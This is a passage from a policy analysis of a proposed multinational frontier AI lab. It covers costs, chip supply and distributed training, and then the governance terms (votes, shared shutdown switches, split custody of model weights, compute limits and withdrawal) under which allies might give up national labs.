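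The expense would be large but not impossible for the founding members. At $125 billion a year, it would be about 0.5 percent of the combined annual output of the EU, Canada and Australia, which is roughly $25 trillion. If they shared the cost by size of economy, Germany would pay about $25 billion a year, Canada $11 billion and Australia $9 billion. Using round figures for recent budgets, that is about 4 percent of German federal spending, 3 percent of Canada's and 2 percent of Australia's. The EU could not fund the project from its own budget, because the project would take more than half of that budget each year.

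Abecassis and colleagues arrive at much lower costs because they estimate the price of a single leading training run, which they project to rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and of the largest cluster, which they project to rise from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. A lab also needs compute for experiments, failed runs and its own AI agents, and Leicht thinks these require far more than the final run. The projections also extend past trends, and Abecassis and colleagues cite forecasts several times higher. A government should treat their figures as a minimum.

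### Who has the chips

Both estimates assume that members can pool enough chips, but they currently have few. The figures below are in H100 equivalents, and the last line uses the same ratio of 2.5 to one.

| Capacity | H100 equivalents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| United States, October 2025 | 1,079,000 | Abecassis and colleagues |
| China, October 2025 | 231,000 | Abecassis and colleagues |
| G7 without the United States, October 2025 | 79,000 | Abecassis and colleagues |
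| United States, early 2026 | about 1,400,000 | RAND |
| Europe, early 2026 | about 123,000 | RAND |
| United States, 2030 | at least 19,400,000 | RAND |
| Europe, 2030 | about 3,200,000 | RAND |
| Leicht's lab after four years | about 7,500,000 | calculated |

The figures from RAND, an American research institute, come from *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026). Leicht's proposed lab would need about 60 times the computing capacity Europe had at the start of 2026, and more than twice what Europe is likely to have by 2030. Pooling existing sites would not provide enough chips, so a joint lab would have to buy millions of new ones.

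Abecassis and colleagues expected five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. The EU has since set much smaller minimum sizes for gigafactories to open, and the first sites may not open until late 2028 or 2029. So the argument that coordinated European capacity would probably be enough within a few years is weaker than it was in 2025.

### How several sites can train one model

If no country can host a large enough site, a lab might link sites in several countries. In ordinary training, groups of chips each process different text and work out how the weights should change. The groups then average their results before each update. This requires exchanging huge amounts of data, so developers usually keep the chips in one place.

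Distributed training reduces these exchanges. Each site independently trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then exchange only the total change in their weights, combine the changes and resume training from the same updated model.

For a model with 671 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, a full set of changes is about 1.3 trillion bytes. Sending it between sites takes 107 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange changes after every step, the run takes nearly twelve times as long. If they exchange changes every 500 steps, they compute for 5,000 seconds between exchanges, and the delay adds about 2 percent.

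Waiting to combine the copies lets them drift apart, which may produce a slightly worse model for the same amount of computing. Engineers can also compress the changes or send them while training continues. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* treats low bandwidth as the most important technical problem. It estimates that training a model of this size over home internet connections would take 5,000 years without such methods.

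*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centers from volunteers who train models together over the internet. A government lab would be much more like a large company, because it could choose its sites and lay fast cables between them.

### What RAND found and what developers have shown

Andersson Lipcsey and Negele considered three obstacles to training frontier models in Europe: power, compute and politics. They found that distributed training helps most with power, because utilities are more willing to supply several smaller sites than a single very large one, and the sites can wait in different countries' grid connection queues at once. It also helps with politics, because more governments get a data center. It doesn't add chips, but it could let Europe combine clusters that are individually too small for frontier work.

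Negele also co-wrote the Oxford blueprint, so the study is not an independent check on it. But the study's conclusion about chips goes against the blueprint's optimism. It recommends practical steps for the EU: mapping spare grid capacity and fibre links, approving some sites in advance and clarifying how data rules apply to cross-border training.

Companies have already linked distant sites to train AI models. OpenAI has said that it trained GPT-4.5, released in 2025, across several data centers. Aigazine's *Decentralized AI training* reports that Nvidia trained its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model across sites 1,000 kilometres apart without a meaningful loss of performance. *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026) describes a Google method that uses standard network links between remote sites and continues training when hardware fails. With eight data centers, it needs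 about 0.84 gigabits per second between sites, compared with roughly 198 gigabits per second for the conventional approach.

Volunteers have trained smaller models over the open internet. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece by a supporter of the method, puts the largest at 72 billion parameters. Parameter count is a weak indicator of capability, and none of these examples shows that several governments can jointly train a frontier model. OpenAI, Google and Nvidia each had a single management that could set priorities and fix problems at every site.

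A coalition would have more trouble keeping its sites working together. If one member installed its chips two years late, or a government diverted its site during an energy shortage, the others would have to slow down or continue with less. In the simplest version, every site also holds the full weights, which makes them harder to protect.

### Separate offers and slow decisions

Leicht worries most that the United States would persuade members to leave one at a time. For example, it could offer Britain large data centers and an exemption from export controls, and he doubts that Britain would refuse. He would at first leave out members whose commitment is in doubt and have the others irrevocably commit most of their money and infrastructure. A country that left early would also lose its ownership stake.

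The risk of losing a member grows with the number of governments. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of leaving per year, the chance of losing at least one over four years is 46 percent with three members and 87 percent with ten. The EU would count as one member only if its own governments settled their disagreements first. Australia and the EU have also signed Pax Silica, which gives Washington an existing relationship through which to make them a better offer, though it does not forbid them to join such a lab.

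Joint decisions could also be slow. Tan and colleagues cite the EU's Gaia-X cloud project, the Galileo satellites and the ITER fusion reactor as warnings about political interference or unsteady support. They want commercial managers, no permanent national quotas and a plan to shut the company down if it fails. Airbus is an awkward model for a lab without quotas, because its members divided the work by country, with Britain making wings and Germany making fuselages. A government that pays for a large part of the lab will probably want some of the jobs.

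Leicht would keep officials out of technical decisions and have each government appoint a senior "czar" to deal with the project. These measures might help with everyday disputes, but they would not settle a serious one, such as whether to release a dangerous model.

### Depending on American suppliers

All of the designs rely on American chips, which Leicht considers the greatest practical danger. He proposes that if Washington blocked sales, the coalition should stop supplying what American chip companies need, above all ASML's chipmaking machines. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby for the sales to continue.

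The threat has some force, because no other company makes an equivalent of ASML's most advanced machines. But the chipmakers could keep using the ones they have, so a ban on new machines would take time to hurt them. It would also eventually reduce the supply of chips for the coalition's own lab. Leicht's plan would be stronger with South Korea, which makes much of the memory that AI chips need, but he does not expect the country to be a reliable member.

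The lab would also depend on American models at first. Leicht expects AI agents to do most of the work at a frontier developer by 2027, and the project would have no competitive agents of its own. He would spend $3 billion on foreign agents over the first 18 months, but Anthropic already limits how others may use its best models to develop frontier models. He also wants to hire researchers from American labs, partly for the methods they would bring. He thinks this capability leakage will become harder as American labs share less information internally.

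### Is a frontier model the right goal?

Some critics would spend the money on using AI instead of training it. Brookings argues for binding, reciprocal public purchasing, which would give middle-power suppliers reliable customers, income and usage data. A hospital or factory needs a model that works well with its equipment, but may not need the strongest one. If several good suppliers remain available, a country could gain more from helping thousands of such users than from owning a lab.

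The case for a lab depends on those suppliers becoming unavailable. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press developers not to publish their most capable models, and they think countries that use weaker ones will lose ground economically. They favor starting a lab early because they expect entry to get harder. They argue that members would gain researchers, data and the ability to run AI in public services even if the lab never reached the frontier.

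Leicht agrees that losing access is a danger but thinks a lab that follows a few months behind is the wrong response. If governments keep the best models closed, followers will have nothing to copy, and being second will not protect them. If the best models stay on sale, importing them is cheaper. His argument is persuasive about military advantage but too strict about other uses. A bank that loses its American supplier would rather have a year-old model than none, and keeping such a model available costs much less than $500 billion. But an older open model could also provide that protection without a new joint lab.

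### When the lab adds an entrant

The joint lab would not fully count as an entrant, however good its models were, as long as Washington could stop it by refusing it chips. If it did secure its supplies, its effect on the number of entrants would depend on what its members could have done alone.

If the lab has a chance *q* of becoming an entrant, and its existence reduces the sum of the members' chances of becoming entrants separately by *d*, then the expected number of entrants changes by *q* − *d*, leaving aside how outsiders react.

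| Illustrative case | Members' total without the lab | Members' total with the lab | Lab's chance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one member has any chance, and it is small | 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 | +0.20 |
| Four members could each succeed | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

The situation in December 2026 is closer to the small-chance case. France has the best-funded independent developer in the EU but cannot realistically reach the frontier at its present spending, and the others are further behind. A successful joint lab would therefore probably add one entrant, much as the French, German and Italian agreement of 1957–58 might have given three countries a bomb that two of them would not have built.

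Chatham House (2026) reports that geopolitical tension, military demand and fear of dependence are pushing more countries to develop their own AI. If cheaper training methods later made several national programs realistic, a pooled project that replaced them might reduce the number of entrants, though governments would still have to be persuaded not to start new ones.

The four designs differ in how far they would forestall separate national projects. Leicht's lab would absorb existing companies, which removes some possible rivals at the start. Tan and colleagues' design would keep a national branch in every country, and each branch could become the core of a separate effort after a dispute. Tapestry would give participants working models and practice in training them, which could make independent programs easier.

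Current European policy also divides support among several projects. SPRIND, a German government agency, is running a €125 million competition to create at least three frontier labs, according to Kooperation International's *European Sovereignty in AI*. The winners should each be able to raise €1 billion from 2028. *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (European Commission, 2026) announced support for another group, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model in all 24 official EU languages. *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that, in February 2026, plans for what seems to have been an early version of EFAI included helping researchers start companies. These projects may produce useful competition, but they do not bring European work together in one lab.

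### How Washington and Beijing might respond

There is good evidence that Washington could obstruct a joint lab. The June order showed that it can use export controls on models at short notice, even when allies are not the target. The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to let the Commerce Department license remote access to American technology. If enacted, the bill could affect a lab that rented American chips abroad while waiting for its own.

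Whether Washington would use these powers against allies is much less certain. Leicht thinks officials might dismiss the lab as hopeless and let Nvidia sell to it, then reconsider if it began to succeed. He also expects the United States to offer individual members better terms. Both responses are plausible, but the evidence for them comes mostly from how Washington has treated other projects, such as its refusal to launch Symphonie without conditions. EFAI is days old and too small to threaten an American developer, so it does not yet show how Washington would respond.

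There is even less evidence about how Beijing would respond. Jie Tang, who works on the Chinese GLM models, attended the Tapestry workshop in person or online, but his attendance is weak evidence of Chinese policy. China might welcome a lab that made allies less dependent on the United States, and even offer it chips. It might instead see a second Western frontier lab as a threat, especially if the members shared its models with their armies. In that case, China could restrict exports of the raw materials that chipmakers need, or keep publishing strong free models so that fewer companies would pay for the lab's.

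## What partners would require before giving up a national frontier lab

A joint lab reduces the number of entrants only if its members stop building frontier models separately. No government has yet agreed to this, so the terms exist only in proposals. The most detailed is a draft treaty by the philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). MacAskill defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite organisation, and expects many of its details to be wrong.

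The United States would found the project with its closest intelligence partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that matter to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The project would hire one or more companies to develop the models. Members would get ownership and votes, and would stop frontier training outside the project. Other states could buy in or promise not to train frontier models. That promise would put them "in good standing" and earn them cheap access to some models and a little equity.

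France is not among the founders, although it has the best-funded independent developer in the EU. The draft reserves 10 percent of the equity for states in good standing, dividing half equally and half by population. France would therefore get less than 0.1 percent unless it bought more, which is little compensation for giving up a national program.

### Votes on training and release

A government without its own lab might fear that the United States would release a dangerous model, or hold back a useful one, without consulting it. Votes could protect it, but the draft allocates them by equity. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 percent together. States in good standing would hold 10 percent, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale to other countries and to companies. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States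 could make them even if everyone else objected.

Major decisions, such as choosing a contractor, deploying a model, releasing its weights or changing the treaty, need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). If all the equity carried votes, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach two-thirds, and the other eight founders together would have barely enough votes to supply them. Any four founders could also block a major decision by refusing consent, however few votes they had.

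Companies can hold equity but cannot vote, so each percentage point of equity they buy reduces the total number of votes and raises the American share of those that remain.

| Who holds the 23 points | Voting points | American share of votes | Points Washington still needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries hold all | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Companies hold half | 88.5 | 58.8% | 7.0 |
| Companies hold all | 77 | 67.5% | none |
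| Companies hold all, and states in good standing have no vote | 67 | 77.6% | none |

Once companies held 22 of the 23 points, the United States would have two-thirds of the votes by itself. It might even have that share from the start, because the project would sell these points in stages and unsold equity would presumably have no votes. The only check on Washington would then be the requirement that the founders consent. MacAskill includes this rule in his summary of the plan, but his treaty text requires only two-thirds of the votes. A careful partner would insist on adding the rule to the treaty, or on a voting cap like the 40 percent limit that Intelsat adopted in 1973.

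The list of major decisions also has a gap, because the project's general safety policy needs two-thirds of the votes but starting a particular training run does not. American law could also override the votes. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Washington might likewise forbid the members from deploying a model abroad after they had voted to do so.

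### A veto over the machines

Votes would not protect the other partners if the United States took over the data centers once the project had built AGI. The draft therefore gives the leaders of all nine founding countries access to switches that can shut the data centers down. These switches would cover all the project's computing, while West Germany's veto in the proposed NATO fleet would have covered only 200 missiles.

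The draft does not settle whether one country could use a switch without the others. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a mechanism that could set how many countries it would take. Each chip would need an operating licence, which several governments would renew with cryptographic signatures. If *n* governments hold signing keys and a licence needs *k* signatures, then *n* − *k* + 1 refusals stop the chip. With nine founders and six required signatures, four refusals would be enough, and if all nine had to sign, any one founder could stop the chips.

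Giving every member a veto also lets any one of them block the project until its demands are met. Suppose each of nine founders has an independent 2 percent chance per year of misusing its veto or losing control of it. The chance that at least one does so is about 17 percent a year, but the chance that four do is about 1 in 50,000. Aarne and Petrie expect lagging states to use a veto mainly as leverage to make the leaders slow down or share technology.

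MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept shared switches. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of his proposal, he mentions a milder arrangement in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. But half of the project's computing would be in the United States, and if the United States owned the chips on its soil, the other founders couldn't destroy that half.

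The hardware is not ready either. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those most useful for treaties, including enforcement built into chips, are the least mature. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for wide deployment. On that timeline, work that began now would finish between 2032 and 2034. It is already possible to cut the power to an entire building, but the host government controls the building.

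### Custody of the weights

Partners might also fear that the host would keep the model and lock them out. MacAskill proposes encrypting the weights and distributing the parts, so that two-thirds of the founders must agree before anyone can decrypt them. He suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing.

In the simplest version, two of three governments must cooperate to recover the decryption key. The project turns the key into a number and draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at that number. Each government receives a different point on the line, away from that axis. Any two governments can combine their points to find the line and recover the key. With suitable arithmetic, one point alone reveals nothing about the key. To require six governments out of nine, the project would use a polynomial of degree five, which takes six points to determine.

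Encrypting the weights protects a stored model well but a running model poorly, because chips have to decrypt the weights to use them. A government with physical control of the machines could try to copy the weights while the model was running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two stronger arrangements. The project could encrypt the weights so that only particular chips can decrypt them. It could also divide the model between sites so that, for example, an American site computed most layers and a Dutch site computed one. The United States could not then run the model without Dutch help, though with enough chips it might be able to train a replacement layer.

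Tight security also conflicts with spreading the project across several countries. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have drafted rules for protecting models from the most capable states. The rules would keep each working copy of the weights inside a single facility and limit how much data could leave it. Larger transfers would travel on encrypted physical media, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that this may make training across several sites infeasible. They also point out that manufacturers do not design commercial AI chips to resist physical attack, the kind a host could most easily carry out.

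Thiergart and colleagues want to make this level of security possible by 2028 or 2029. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists a tamper-proof module for model weights as something still to be developed. A partner that joined before this security was available would mostly have to trust the host.

### Computing sites on home soil

The host cannot cut off computing at a partner's own site by changing its export rules. Under the draft, the other eight founders would share half of the project's computing. If they divided it equally, each would have 6.25 percent of the total, or one-eighth of the American capacity.

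If a partner had a model to run, that would be enough to keep its ministries and hospitals supplied with AI after a break with Washington, but not enough to keep up in training. The eight could match the Americans only by staying together, and the United States could offer each of them separate terms. The other partners would still worry that a host might use its site to break away.

### Access, safety information and revenue

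A government that gives up its own models will want a guarantee that it can use the shared ones, especially after the United States cut access in June 2026. That month, the Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reported that G7 leaders had discussed access for "trusted partners". *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in July the US government was still deciding which NATO allies could use the models that were best at hacking.

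A treaty promise might not be enough for a partner. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a January 2025 American rule that put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control and sorted countries into three tiers. The government withdrew the rule but kept the legal authority behind it, so a partner would want an exemption from such controls written into American law.

Under MacAskill's draft, members could buy frontier chips and pay to use the models that the project chose to release. But Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from automated AI research inside the labs, so members with access only to released models might miss the most valuable ones.

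Aarne and Petrie suggest putting copies of the model on secure chips that the partner holds. The partner could use the model in private but could not extract the weights, and nobody could take the copy back. This would address partners' fear of being cut off better than any contract, but it depends on the same immature hardware as the operating licences.

Partners would also want safety information, since an accident or a dangerous release could harm them wherever the lab was. Recent British experience shows how weak an informal arrangement can be. The UK AI Security Institute tests new models by agreement with their developers. In September, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute did. By 11 October the White House had reversed a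 decision to block British testing, according to press reports cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

The draft treaty does not include test results among the members' benefits. Without those results, a government voting on whether to deploy a model would have to rely on the developer's word. It would probably want its own testers inside the lab, with a right to report before the vote.

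A share of revenue addresses the fear that a partner will pay for an industry whose profits go to someone else. Founders would invest and earn in proportion to their equity, so the eight partners would average 1.9 percent each. If the project made $100 billion in a year, an average share would be $1.9 billion. But the project would pay its contractors, probably American companies, and high fees would leave less profit to share. The partners could refuse a contractor if the consent rule applied, but the draft does not list fees among the major decisions. Even a fair share of the profits would do little to reassure a government that worried mainly about losing access.

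### What a member would renounce

The older of two other proposals would require much more of partners. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed making a single international facility the only legal place in the world to develop advanced AI. They suggested a neutral location such as Singapore. Signatories would have cloud companies block any other training run above 10^24 operations and would lower the limit as methods improved. In return, all members would share the scientific and economic benefits, though only carefully selected researchers would see the most advanced work.

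MAGIC would leave the fewest entrants if governments obeyed it, but its benefits are vague, and Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss whether a worldwide ban is politically possible. They give no voting rules, so a government could not tell what influence it would get in return for closing its lab. Their compute limit is also out of date, since about 1,000 H100 chips, running at the 40 percent of capacity assumed earlier, could reach it in a month.

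An open investment model would require much less of partners, because shareholders would not have to renounce anything. Private companies would keep developing AGI under the host country's laws, and foreign governments and citizens could buy shares with votes and dividends. The host would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreigners to sell. This arrangement is far easier to set up because it builds on existing property law. A government with a large stake might also feel less urgency about building its own AI models. But the host could still restrict exports, so the governments most afraid of losing access would have good reason to keep their labs.

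MacAskill's draft is between the two, but his summary and the treaty text differ on what members would give up. In the summary, members ban all frontier training outside the project. The treaty text only requires them to get approval for training runs above 10^27 operations and to accept oversight that must verify the model is not gaining the ability to "meaningfully automate AI R&D".

The computing limit in the treaty text would not force any allied lab to close today. A year of EFAI's reported computing, or 90 days on a whole expanded gigafactory, would come to less than a third of the limit. For now, the limit would mainly constrain American companies, but it would start to matter to an ally that could later afford much more computing.

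By then, the United States might have changed the limit. The draft lets the organisation adjust the limit later, and its list of major decisions includes neither these adjustments nor the approval of individual training runs. Unless members treated a new limit as an amendment to the treaty, the United States could lower it with its own votes alone. It could also approve American runs and refuse allied ones. Partners would need both kinds of decision to require the founders' consent.

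A limit on the type of training would more directly address the danger that worries MacAskill, AI that rapidly improves AI. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal to restrict AI research skills while encouraging others, such as forecasting, but its author is unsure that this is technically feasible. A model that writes good software also helps AI researchers, so a ministry training a coding assistant could face a dispute over the model's purpose.

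Any definition the members chose would have to cover training abroad, distillation and large runs that a developer splits among several computing providers. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute.

### Checking the promise as limits age

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the checking into three tasks: watching known data centers, tracking new chips and finding hidden sites. They think the first two stay feasible as limits fall, because inspectors can follow individual chips and only a few companies make them.

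Hidden data centers are the weak point in verifying that partners have given up their national labs. Satellites can reliably find data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Public records help only partly. Epoch AI has located the data centers that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Epoch was looking for large sites, so governments with inspectors and intelligence could do better.

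A site of 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of capacity performs about 4 × 10^18 operations per second. Dividing each limit by that rate gives how long the largest site that could be hidden would take to reach it.

| Limit in operations | Where it comes from | Time for a site with 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | Intelsat for AGI | 7.9 years |
| 10^26 | proposed update of the EU threshold | 290 days |
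| 10^25 | EU AI Act, which adds safety duties above it | 29 days |
| 10^24 | MAGIC | 3 days |

Satellites could therefore help enforce a limit of 10^27 but would be of little use for MAGIC's lower one. Better training methods would gradually weaken even the higher limit. If the computing needed for a given level of capability halved each year, then after three years the hidden site could train the equivalent of today's 10^27 model in one year instead of eight. Newer chips, which do more work per watt, would shorten the time further. Built-in meters that count each chip's operations would probably take more than three years to arrive.

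Members would then have to choose between a fixed limit on training compute that allowed dangerous models and a lower limit that they could not check and that might catch ordinary commercial work. The EU's experience suggests they would be slow to adjust the limit. EU law allows changes to its compute threshold but has no automatic formula for them, while the compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months.

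When the limit no longer works, the members could still restrict the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such restrictions, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, though some are not ready to use. Reviewing an ally's code would reveal far more about its methods than counting its chips.

The satellite figures probably overstate the risk of a secret lab among allies. A secret lab in Germany or Japan would need thousands of traceable chips, a large power connection and hundreds of engineers who all kept quiet. Allies are more likely to disagree openly, for example over whether the agreement covers military models.

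### Leaving the project, or seizing it

MacAskill's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Finke (2026) explains in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members can leave such a treaty only if all of them agree, if they originally meant to allow it, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. The draft's terms are interim, but the permanent ones could come as late as 2045. Few governments would give up a lab under a treaty this hard to leave, when even the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members leave on three months' notice.

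Finke recommends a five-year term for an agreement to limit training compute, with withdrawal on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. He chose four months because developers have built a frontier data center in about that time. That notice period would suit a joint project less well, because a country that had closed its lab would need years to rebuild a team. For the right to withdraw to be useful, the country would have to keep some researchers, some chips and perhaps an older model. These would also help it become a national entrant after it left.

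The other members would also want to stop a departing government from taking the project's methods. Hausenloy and colleagues propose secrecy agreements backed by prison sentences and a ban on similar work afterwards. Thiergart and colleagues also want restrictions on former staff who had the most sensitive access. Such rules can restrain individuals, but a government that had left could refuse to enforce them and hire its own citizens. Losing its equity and its supply of chips would probably deter it more.

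The opposite danger is that the host seizes the project. Aarne and Petrie model an agreement between two rival blocs and find that it could hold under fairly mild conditions. In their example, each side values winning an AI race at no more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power, the first side to break away has at most a 75 percent chance of winning, and a race carries at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. In a simplified version where the existing balance is worth 1 and defeat or catastrophe 0, breaking away is worth at most 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.01, about the same as staying.

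The United States would have a better chance than that against its partners, because it would host half of the machines and most of the companies. At 90 percent, breaking away is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.22. The partners would need to lower that figure, either by making a seized project harder to run or by making retaliation more damaging to the United States. MacAskill lists several threats they could make before joining, such as withholding chipmaking equipment or starting a rival program. The equipment would still give them leverage after they joined, but the threat of a rival program would be much weaker once they had closed their labs.

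Partners would be wise to close their national labs last. Belfield's allied partnership would start with a pilot project, expand if it went well, and only then absorb the remaining national and private efforts. During the pilot, members could find out whether they received the models, the test results and a say in decisions. Keeping their labs open during this period gives them more protection than switches and split keys that nobody has yet built to the necessary standard, but the number of potential entrants would not fall for the first few years.
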